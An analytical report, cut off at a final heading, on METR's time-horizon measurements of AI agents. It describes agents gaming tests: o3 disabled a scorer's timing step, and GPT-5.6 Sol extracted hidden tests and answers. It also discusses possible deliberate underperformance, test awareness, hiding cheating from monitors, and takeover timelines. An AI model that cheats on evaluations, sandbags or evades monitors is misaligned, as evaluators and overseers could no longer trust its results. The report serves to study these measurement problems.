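Lee estimated in April that tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would keep the benchmark useful for at least another couple of years. Going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 160 hours takes 3.7 doublings. That would take about two years at the older pace of one doubling every six or seven months, but only a little over 13 months at the pace METR reported in November. The benchmark would stop being useful even sooner, because the estimates become unreliable well before the horizon reaches the longest task.

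### The update of November 20, 2026

METR's new task suite, TH2, appeared in Kinniment and colleagues' report on public models' abilities relevant to AI research. The suite adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal relays an account from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and the exponential trend has continued.

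If Astra's work-week horizon is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, Astra would fail about half of tasks that long. The simplified formula would put its 80% horizon at around 10 hours. Faisal's headline that AI can finish a week's worth of human work leaves out the failure rate.

A work-week horizon in 2026 is earlier than the older trend implied. Lee wrote in April that models would reach week-long tasks some time in 2027 if the horizon doubled every six or seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* was closer, saying it was no longer plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at the recent pace.

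To measure longer tasks, METR accepted less certain human completion times. It had estimated these times for 21 of the 170 tasks in the original suite, but Faisal notes that most of the times in the new suite are estimates. If METR guesses too high for some tasks and too low for others, much of the error will cancel out. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that this kind of uncertainty barely affects the doubling time. Guessing too high, or too low, for all the longest tasks would be more serious, because only the newest models have horizons in that range.

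Opus 4.6 and Astra, released about seven months apart in February and September 2026, illustrate the danger. The table shows how the implied doubling time changes if tasks that METR lists as 40 hours long really take people 20 or 80 hours.

| Real length of tasks listed as 40 hours | Doublings since Opus 4.6 (12 hours) | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.7 | 9.5 months |
| 40 hours | 1.7 | 4.0 months |
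| 80 hours | 2.7 | 2.6 months |

This comparison exaggerates the effect because it uses only two models, measured on different suites, whereas METR fits its trend through many. But a twofold error is well within the range Barry gives for METR's estimates of single tasks, and here it is enough to change the pace from slower than the original trend to faster than any METR has published.

The error could go either way. Software projects often overrun, so people may underestimate how long a week-long task takes, which would make the horizons too short. But choosing tasks because they seem long tends to select those whose length METR has overestimated.

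Even when the human times are correct, a task that takes people longer is not necessarily harder for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that a half-hour task is barely harder for models than a two-minute one. In October, they advised readers to look at diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. These plots compare each task's human time with its difficulty for AI agents.

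Six weeks later, METR's report included a section of robustness checks and appendices on time-horizon diagnostics, difficulty estimation and a modelling method called MCI. These checks matter more for TH2 than for the earlier suites because outsiders have fewer measured human times to test it against.

The new ceiling may not last long either. A horizon of one working month, 167 hours, is only two doublings beyond Astra's horizon of one work week. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model released in the spring of 2027 would reach it, and METR would need tasks lasting several months to find that model's upper limit.

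### Tasks that call for judgment

Longer tasks also raise a problem that money can't solve. Lee points out that over weeks or months, a project's goals may change, people have to deal with one another, and they may still disagree at the end about whether the work was good. METR's earlier tasks avoid these problems because a program can score them. If METR just made such tasks longer, it would test models on week-long jobs with a clear right answer, which are a small part of the week-long jobs people do.

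Models are likely to do better on checkable work because developers train them with rewards from automatic checks. This method, called reinforcement learning, is much harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a new research direction. The central question about the horizon chart, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized by Newsroom America, is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

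METR included some tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first task is close to METR's own work, so its staff are well placed to judge the results, but their standard is demanding. Many research ideas that people propose come to nothing, so the models' complete failure would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the share of human proposals the same researchers would find useful. The philosophy task has a human comparison, but it tests whether a model can recognize a good argument, which is only one part of doing research.

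The designs have improved. METR rated the performance of newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal's summary that no model cleared the bar fits the verdict on usefulness better than this rating. The two findings are compatible if a design can be good enough to pass but not one METR would choose to run.

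The results don't establish Faisal's other conclusion, that AI is improving far more slowly where nobody can say for sure what good work looks like. They show that models are at a lower level on these tasks than on coding, but going from clearly below the bar to slightly above it in a year could be slow or fast. The ratings rank performances without measuring the distance between them, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time to compare with 3.6 months.

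There are also only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on the report, told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends on it to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been appointed a professor at Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He thinks a fuller understanding needs much more work.

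Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published evidence of a similar gap in everyday research. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, the simplified formula predicts a success rate of about 93% on a three-hour task. OpenAI's hours are not quite comparable to METR's, because OpenAI's staff know their own code and METR's contractors are new to each task. Even so, a model that can do half of METR's week-long tasks may still need help with about half of the research tasks that would take a person a few hours.

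## What counts as a success when agents cheat or recognize a test

METR runs each model only 30 times on tasks of 16 hours or more, six times on each of five tasks, so a few wrong scores can change a strong model's horizon considerably. Scores can be wrong because the program that assigns them checks something narrower than the whole job, such as whether the code produces the expected output, and an agent can sometimes pass that check without doing the work.

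METR counts it as cheating when an agent exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Another common name for this is reward hacking. METR's tests don't reward the model for its score, but METR thinks models learned the habit in training, where high scores earned a reward.

### How agents pass without doing the work

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that altered the tests or found the answer the scorer would compare with theirs. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program looked up the correct result the scorer had already calculated and disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the real running time. The answer was therefore right and appeared to take almost no time.

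METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan respected the user's intention, and it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably defended what it had done. On one task, METR added instructions not to cheat, and o3 still cheated in most runs. METR knows of only one comparable case among the people it has timed, although they earn more for better scores. People can also cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally catches someone doing that.

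An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST tasks and at least 30% of its runs on RE-Bench's eight-hour research problems. One likely reason for the difference is that agents could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench. Cheating at the HCAST rate would hardly affect a time-horizon estimate, but cheating at the RE-Bench rate could change it.

### How METR looks for it

After a model finishes its runs, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious ones, and its staff look for others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the final scores. Under METR's standard rule, a run counts as a failure if the agent cheated, even if the scoring program passed it.

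This process misses some cheating. In 2025 METR compared two filters on the same set of runs by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One filter picked out unusually high scores, and the other used a language model to read the records. The language model found four cases of cheating and the high-score filter found three. Two of these were the same, so METR found five in total. Biologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and the same calculation here (4 × 3 / 2) gives six cases. This estimate is based on very few cases and assumes that the filters miss cases independently. Well-hidden cheating would probably escape both, so the true number could be higher.

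The filters also flag many runs that involve no cheating, and even a careful reviewer can't always tell the difference. One task permits only a small set of operations, and models often use others. They may be breaking the rule to get a better score, or they may have lost track of it. In another task, METR counted it as cheating when agents tried to read answers that they wrongly believed were available. METR expects such judgments to get harder, because it takes expertise to tell a legitimate shortcut from cheating, and models' solutions are becoming more sophisticated.

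### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not yet publicly available. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with ReAct, its simple scaffold. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

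METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways. The last column of the table shows the doubling time since GPT-5 that each result implies. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January table and came out 323 days before the report on Sol.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Doublings since GPT-5 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.7 | 194 days |
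| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 4.3 | 75 days |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | over 6.2 | under 52 days |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the gap is 18 months of progress. Under METR's usual rule, the pace since GPT-5 almost exactly matches the long-run trend of doubling every 196 days, while under the most generous rule it is nearly four times as fast. METR's March correction may have reduced GPT-5's horizon somewhat, which would shorten all three doubling times.

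Fitting a trend line through many models reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose ten models are released three months apart, all exactly on a trend where the horizon doubles every four months. If the scoring rule raises the last model's horizon by 4.6 doublings, the fitted line's doubling time drops to three months, which would look like a substantial acceleration.

A small number of long runs can produce this spread. With the simplified curve from the previous section, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of 41%, 82% and 94% on 16-hour tasks. Over 30 runs, the lowest and highest rates differ by about 16 successes.

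METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the suite's 16-hour limit. Dropping the runs with cheating left no data for several of the informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour figure depends on whether the reviewers found the cheating and classified it correctly. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

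METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly better at software and research tasks than the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge the risk of one model, but it can't show whether progress has accelerated, because it relies partly on the assumption that the trend has continued.

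### What each rule measures

The rule that best estimates an agent's honest ability depends on when the agent cheats. If an agent could honestly solve 40% of a set of long tasks, it would fail six of ten runs without cheating. It might cheat only when it is stuck, in five of those six runs, or it might cheat in half of all runs, whether or not it could have solved the task.

| When the agent cheats | Cheating fails | Cheating runs dropped | Cheating succeeds |
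|---|---|---|---|
| Only when stuck | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| In half of all runs, regardless of difficulty | 20% | 40% | 70% |

For the agent that cheats when stuck, counting cheating as failure gives the correct success rate. Dropping the cheating runs doubles its apparent rate, because most of the remaining runs are successes. For the agent that cheats whether or not it is stuck, dropping those runs gives the correct rate, and the strict rule of counting them as failures gives a rate that is too low. In both cases, the true rate lies between the strict and generous results or equals one of them, provided the reviewers found all the cheating and flagged no honest runs.

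Real models probably do some of both. In June 2026 METR reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. This sounds more like the agent that cheats when stuck, and it suggests that Sol's 71 hours is too high. But o3 eventually cheated in every run on one RE-Bench task, so those runs can't show whether it could have succeeded honestly.

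Counting cheating as success measures the scorer's quality as much as the model's ability. Human working time also stops indicating difficulty, since a trick that defeats the scorer of a 30-hour task may be no harder to find than one that defeats the scorer of a one-hour task. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* translates 270 hours into nearly seven working weeks, but the figure doesn't mean that Sol could do seven weeks of a programmer's work. Finding such tricks takes skill that matters for computer security, but METR's scale doesn't measure that skill.

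The strict rule is the best of the three for monitoring acceleration. AI can speed up AI research only by producing results that are real. A training program that merely appears to run faster does not speed up development of the next model, and someone has to spend time discovering the deception.

The strict rule, however, measures ability and willingness to follow instructions together. If Sol could really reach a horizon of 71 hours without cheating, and its successor had the same ability but never cheated, the measured horizon would rise from 11.3 hours to 71. That is 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress at four months per doubling, without any gain in ability. The developer would get more useful work from the new model, but this source of growth runs out once cheating reaches zero, so extrapolating from it would be a mistake.

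Publishing the results under all three rules, as METR did for Sol, lets readers check whether an apparent acceleration depends on the choice of rule. A better remedy is to repair the scorer and run the agent again, so that it has to solve the task or fail. METR similarly recommends that developers who find cheating in training fix the fault the model exploited instead of penalizing the model. Older models in the time-horizon series would also need to attempt the repaired tasks, at least those they had passed by cheating.

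### Recognizing a test and holding back

A model could also score below its real ability on purpose (called strategic underperformance, or sandbagging), perhaps because it expects a strong result to bring restrictions. To do this, the model would have to suspect that it was being tested. But a model that recognizes a test might instead try harder, or it might treat the task as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome, which METR considers a possible explanation for some of the cheating.

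Holding back could distort the trend as much as cheating does. Suppose a model with a 40-hour horizon deliberately failed a quarter of its runs at every task length. On the simplified curve, it would succeed on only 37.5% of 40-hour tasks, and it would succeed half the time on 20-hour tasks. At four months per doubling, the model would appear four months less advanced than it was. If its successor then stopped holding back, the chart would show an extra doubling unrelated to progress.

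Better scoring can't correct this, because a deliberate failure and an honest one get the same score. METR therefore looks at the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI review this reasoning. Partly because of that review, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in this conclusion. The same review also found many cases of cheating.

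Two other pieces of METR's work support this method. In one study, models received clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect that use from the reasoning. In the other, OpenAI ran METR's cheating detector on the reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3 and shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the reasoning the detector had flagged was about cheating, but this is little evidence of how much cheating the detector missed. If 5% of the remaining queries had involved cheating, a random sample of ten would still have included none about 60% of the time.

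The study of clues is also less reassuring about models holding back than about cheating. Exploiting a scorer on a hard task usually takes some planning that a reviewer can read, but a model can fail a task on purpose just by leaving a mistake in its code, which may take no written reasoning.

*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by the AI safety group Apollo Research, found that GPT-5 considered the purpose of the environment and what it rewarded in 48.0% of samples. In 14.4%, it reasoned specifically that this was a test of its honesty or ethics. Among samples in which GPT-5 took a covert action, it considered the environment's purpose and rewards more often (72.4%) and reasoned about an honesty or ethics test less often (7.2%). The rates varied widely between Apollo's tests, so this pattern may only reflect which tests prompted which thoughts. It could also mean that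 thinking about the score encourages misconduct while suspecting an ethics test discourages it. None of Apollo's tests measures a time horizon, and GPT-5 may have reasoned in these ways more or less often during METR's coding tasks.

Apollo later found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to Transformer. Sol may be worse at recognizing tests, or, as OpenAI cautioned, it may recognize them without saying so. In its own evaluation, METR saw that Sol still reasoned a good deal about the test environment.

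So far, there is much stronger evidence that models cheat than that they deliberately underperform. METR has caught models from several developers trying to get scores they had not earned, while its review of GPT-5 suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. Undetected cheating is therefore the more pressing concern for the recent trend, and it makes the measured horizons too long.

Detected cheating could fall because models cheat less or because they hide it better. METR warns that if developers penalize models whenever a monitor catches them cheating, the models may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. It says it could become more concerned if future models showed far less misbehavior. Under the strict rule, a model would get a longer horizon whether it had learned to do the work or to hide its cheating.

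## How often the series is updated and how late

METR's checks for cheating take time, which is one reason it often publishes a model's time horizon weeks after the model's release. Anyone who watches the series for signs of an intelligence explosion needs to know how old its newest data point is.

### The work behind one measurement

METR first gets access to the model and learns how it behaves. If the model isn't public yet, the staff also have to set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. For an open-source model, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and retains no data, because most of the tasks are private. They then choose and adjust a scaffold using the small development set of tasks.

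The main test consists of about 1,000 runs, six for each task. In theory they could all finish in about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and METR has to restart some of them. The staff then look for cheating, check that the model had enough tokens, settle any disputed scores and fit the curve. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, and more computing power wouldn't shorten it much because the runs themselves need only about a day. METR is trying to speed it up, but it is small. The Indian Express describes it as a 30-person nonprofit.

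### How long readers wait

METR keeps a dated log of additions to the series. The table compares those dates with the models' release dates.

| Model | Released | Added by METR | Lag in days | Suite used at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 | TH1 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 6, 2025 | −1 | TH1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | 0 | TH1 |
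| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 25 | TH1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | February 3, 2026 | 77 | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | February 4, 2026 | 55 | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | 15 | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 36 | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | May 8, 2026 | 31 | TH1.1 |

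A measurement takes at least a week, so METR can publish one on release day only if it started before the release. The first three lags therefore depend on early access. The last six lags average 40 days. The 15-day lag for Opus 4.6 is close to the minimum, while the lags for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were weeks longer than the work requires. The lag for Mythos Preview starts from Anthropic's announcement because the company at first gave access only to selected organizations.

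The older dates in the log are imprecise. METR's page went live on February 6, 2026, so METR must have added the earlier entries retroactively. The log entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is dated April 4, 2025, 39 days after the model's release, but METR had already reported the model's horizon in the original paper in March.

Every model added before METR introduced TH1.1 on January 29, 2026, first appeared with a value from the older suite. In August 2025, GPT-5's value was 2 hours and 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 50 minutes for the previous record holder, xAI's Grok 4, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments. In December, Opus 4.5's value was 4 hours and 49 minutes, which The Decoder reported as the highest score so far. METR replaced the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 values within six months. The log lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max twice, once for each suite.

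A first value can also be wrong. METR replaced its first value for Opus 4.6 after only eleven days, when it corrected its curve fitting in March, so anyone who had calculated the pace of progress in between would have had to redo the calculation.

### Six months without a new point

From March 2025 to May 2026, METR added models on 15 dates, about once a month on average. The longest gap between additions in that period was 72 days, from April to June 2025. METR added Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, and it was still the newest entry in the log on September 2, 117 days later. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

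METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the TH1.1 suite and reported the results in June, but considered none of the three values robust and did not add the model to the log. There is no sign of an addition in September or October either. The version of the chart that Naam showed in November, on the day of METR's new report, still ended with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's copy of the series couldn't fill the gap because it takes its horizons directly from METR. Some readers made their own estimates. Naam reproduces one by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models.

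The next update came on November 20, 196 days after the Mythos entry, with the report by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Faisal, the report includes GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, so its lag was 78 days, one day longer than Gemini 3 Pro's.

The main cause of the gap was probably a shortage of long tasks, which METR had expected. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) already describes work on longer tasks, so METR needed at least a year to go from building them to publishing results with them. Other work may have contributed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic during the same period. That is a large commitment for an organization of about 30 people, though METR has not given it as a reason for the gap.

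### Which models are missing

METR tells readers not to treat the series as a complete record of the most capable models. It tries to evaluate notable releases, prioritizes measurements that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. In every case, METR publishes a horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in.

METR fits the trend line only to frontier models, so leaving out a weaker model does not affect it. Leaving out one frontier model barely changes the slope if the trend is steady, so the models METR listed as unmeasured may not have mattered much. In June, METR judged that Sol, which came after GPT-5.5, was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

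Omissions matter more when they depend on the result. METR can't vouch for an estimate if the model is too capable for the task suite to measure or cheats too often, and both problems have become more common among the strongest models. METR's usual rule would have put Sol below Mythos Preview and off the trend line, while dropping the runs with cheating would have given it the record by a wide margin. The missing point could have been either an ordinary result or a big jump, so a gap in the chart is not evidence that progress has slowed.

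If METR hurries to test the models that look most impressive, readers will learn of a large improvement sooner than of a disappointing release. The delays of 15 days for Opus 4.6 and 77 days for Gemini 3 Pro fit that pattern, but a busy Christmas could also explain the difference, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### What a lag hides

The chart plots each model at its release date, so a late measurement doesn't distort the doubling time. It does mean that the newest published horizon understates what current models can do. If the lag is L and the doubling time is D, the published horizon is L/D doublings behind the frontier. For example, with a 60-day lag and a four-month doubling time, it is half a doubling behind, so the published record would be about 28 hours when the best public model had already reached 40.

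Before the November report, the newest model on the chart had been announced more than seven months earlier. At the same pace, the horizon would have doubled almost twice in that time, so the best public models could have had nearly four times the horizon of the best one on the chart.

Because of the publication lag, even people who work with these numbers can base forecasts on outdated ones. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR's staff, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of roughly five hours, the longest measured at the time. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 a month earlier, but METR did not publish its horizon, about six hours, until three weeks after her forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that the long-run trend implied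 somewhat less than 20 hours and that she raised her guess because the recent pace might be faster. Within weeks, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The lag made little difference to her forecast, since six hours is not much more than five, and her larger difficulty was telling whether the pace had changed.

### How long a change of pace stays hidden

Recognizing a new pace takes longer than learning about a new model. If the doubling time falls from D₁ to D₂, the frontier rises above the old trend line by

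t × (1/D₂ − 1/D₁)

doublings after a time t. One doubling is a reasonable threshold for taking the change seriously, because the confidence interval for a model such as GPT-5 extends about that far above its estimate. Between February 2025 and April 2026, a model with a new record horizon came out about every 51 days, so the table assumes one every two months and adds a 60-day lag for METR's work. The doubling time before the change is four months.

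| New doubling time | Frontier one doubling above the old trend | First model to show it | METR publishes | Growth in the horizon by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | after 12 months | sixth | after 14 months | 25-fold |
| 2 months | after 4 months | second | after 6 months | 8-fold |
| 1 month | after 1.3 months | first | after 4 months | 16-fold |

These figures are rough. A line fitted through all the new models would show a small change only slightly sooner, because the first few models lie barely above the old trend. On the other hand, the table leaves out the uncertainty in the old trend. For the smaller changes, METR's publication lag is a minor part of the delay. Publishing on release day would shorten the wait from 14 months to 12 in the first row and halve it in the last.

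The speed-up that may have begun in 2024 suggests the table is, if anything, optimistic. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt gave doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. In April 2026, Lee still couldn't say whether the latest acceleration was real.

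Access inside an AI company doesn't remove the delay. Anthropic's own test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025, according to Rodriguez, but METR reported this 13 months later, on November 5, 2026. Little of that delay was writing time, because by Infobae's dates METR had finished its work at the company only a week earlier. Even with results from three unreleased models, METR's estimate of the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, made without those newer models, was 1.7 times. Anthropic's index is not a time horizon, but a change in either trend takes time to confirm because each new model adds only one noisy point.

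### Months of warning, or none

Some of the people most worried about an intelligence explosion expect it on about this timescale. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones points out that most people who fear such outcomes think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

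If Christiano is right, the series could reveal an acceleration too late to be useful as a warning. A fall in the doubling time from four months to two would become clear after about six months, at the start of his range. A fall to three months would become clear only after the whole range had passed.

A faster explosion would be easier to recognize but would leave less time to respond. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Four years of progress at the present pace, or 12 doublings, would take six months if the horizon doubled every 15 days. The first new model, two months in, would be four doublings better than the last one instead of half a doubling, so one result would be enough to show that something had changed. But with a 60-day lag, METR would publish that result in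 the fourth month, after eight of the 12 doublings. If the horizon started at 40 hours, the first model's would be 640 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work. To measure it, METR would need tasks of about that length ready in advance, and the developer would have to release the model instead of keeping it for its own research.

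## What METR needs from developers and what it cannot see

METR can test a public model with an ordinary account, but for most models it needs the developer's cooperation to start testing before the release, read the model's raw reasoning or learn how the company trained it. Developers grant this access voluntarily, and a model they keep to themselves never appears on METR's chart.

### Four kinds of access

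METR can run every task and fit the curve using only a model's public interface. The main drawback is that the public version may do less than the model can. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that developers may make a model decline some requests from the public to prevent its use for hacking. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and a model that refused them would appear to lack the skill. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without such restrictions.

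Pre-release access lets METR do its one to two weeks of work before the public sees the model, but the model may change during the test. OpenAI gave METR an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11 it told METR that the second version was final, but the next day it warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. Nearly all the published results date from after the warning, in the last week before the model's release on November 19.

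A model's written reasoning helps METR judge whether the model scored low on purpose. METR reviewed 81 records of Codex-Max's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered holding back. Only 31 of the records came from tasks in the horizon suite, all from RE-Bench, and METR screened these with an automated monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. If Codex-Max had planned to underperform in 5% of its RE-Bench runs, a monitor with that detection rate would have found nothing in 31 records almost 30% of the time. METR also had no guarantee that OpenAI would delete its data when it used the connection that showed the reasoning, which is a concern because METR keeps most of its tasks private.

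Developers' information about training covers things that METR could hardly learn from tests alone. A developer may have a private tool that would double the model's performance, or may have trained the model to keep some thoughts out of its written reasoning. In either case, METR could run every task correctly and still underestimate what the model can do.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

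Early access let METR review GPT-5's reasoning and publish the model's horizon in time for the release in August 2025. OpenAI also answered METR's new "assurance checklist". The answers covered how capable OpenAI expected the model to be, what its training rewarded, how to get the best performance from it and what tools it could use.

METR relied on the same kinds of statements three months later for Codex-Max, and its report on that model shows which assumptions they supported. The last column of the table adds the effect on the horizon if an assumption were false.

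| METR's assumption | OpenAI's statement | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to mislead METR | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The horizon could be far too short, with no trace in the reasoning |
| The model is not suddenly much better at holding back or tampering | Its abilities fit the growth in training compute, and METR should find its reasoning about as easy to monitor as expected | The horizon could be too short |
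| METR's results agree with what OpenAI knows | OpenAI knew of nothing that contradicted them and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | The horizon could be too short because METR used weaker tools |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and people oversaw its security-critical tasks | Little direct effect |
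| METR's 20-hour upper limit for the next six months is reasonable | Confidential | No effect on this model's horizon, only on the forecast |

METR did not verify OpenAI's statements about Codex-Max and assumed they were true.

METR calculated GPT-5's published time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes from the model's task results. OpenAI's answers only made it less likely that the true figure was much higher. If OpenAI had withheld a tool that doubled GPT-5's horizon, METR's chart would have shown half the true figure of 4 hours and 34 minutes.

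As with scaffolds, incomplete sharing by developers would distort the doubling time only if they shared more for some models than for others. METR has worked with developers since it tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, so a sudden change in how much they share seems unlikely.

### Measuring models without early access

METR can also test a model without the developer's cooperation. The *Featured Research* list on its home page labels the evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 "No company involvement". The Chinese company DeepSeek released these models in December 2024 and January 2025, and METR published its evaluations in February and March 2025. METR could measure what the models did with METR's tools, but DeepSeek had given it no assurances about the models' training or about better tools, so it is safer to treat a horizon measured this way as a minimum.

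A developer may cooperate on one model but not the next. METR lists a joint evaluation of Codex-Max but none of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released three weeks later. GPT-5.2's horizon appeared only in February. Early access does not guarantee a horizon estimate either. METR's *Updates* include a summary, dated September 22, 2026, of a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but the horizon series gained no new point until November.

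METR measured a version of Claude Mythos Preview that its log marks as "(early)". If Anthropic kept improving the model after that, the chart combines an older version's ability with a newer version's release date. If METR's version was a month older than the one Anthropic announced, and horizons double every four months, the announced version's horizon would be about 19% longer. That hardly matters for Mythos Preview, whose horizon METR could only put at 16 hours or more, but a similar gap would matter for someone calculating the pace from two models released a few months apart.

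### Money, contracts and independence

METR gets most of its funding from donors such as the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free computing credit from them for its evaluations and other research.

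The credits give developers some leverage, though METR could probably afford to replace those it needs for the series. Six runs on each of the suite's 162 longer tasks, at 5 million tokens per run, would use about 4.9 billion tokens, or roughly $24,000 per model at an assumed average price of $5 per million. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. However, METR cannot buy early access to a model if the developer refuses to give it.

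Contracts give developers more direct control over what METR publishes. METR evaluated Codex-Max and Sol under nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve each report. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the Codex-Max report only for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

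Developers have less of this kind of control over the horizon than over the rest of a report. Once a model is public, METR may freely publish any part of its evaluation that needed only the access the public now has, which generally includes running the tasks. A developer can delay a horizon estimate by refusing early access, but it can't easily suppress the estimate if METR can test the model after release.

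Critics worry about evaluators' relationship with AI companies more than about any single contract. NPR describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, along with potential conflicts of interest. Experts quoted by Reuters object that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be agreeable if it wants to be invited back. Some of METR's people also come from the industry, including Beth Barnes, its chief executive, and Tom Cunningham, who both used to work at OpenAI.

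METR has nevertheless criticized its partners in public. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much wider access. This is good evidence that METR can criticize a developer without losing that developer's cooperation, though outsiders can't know about evaluations that a company declined to allow.

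### Models inside the companies

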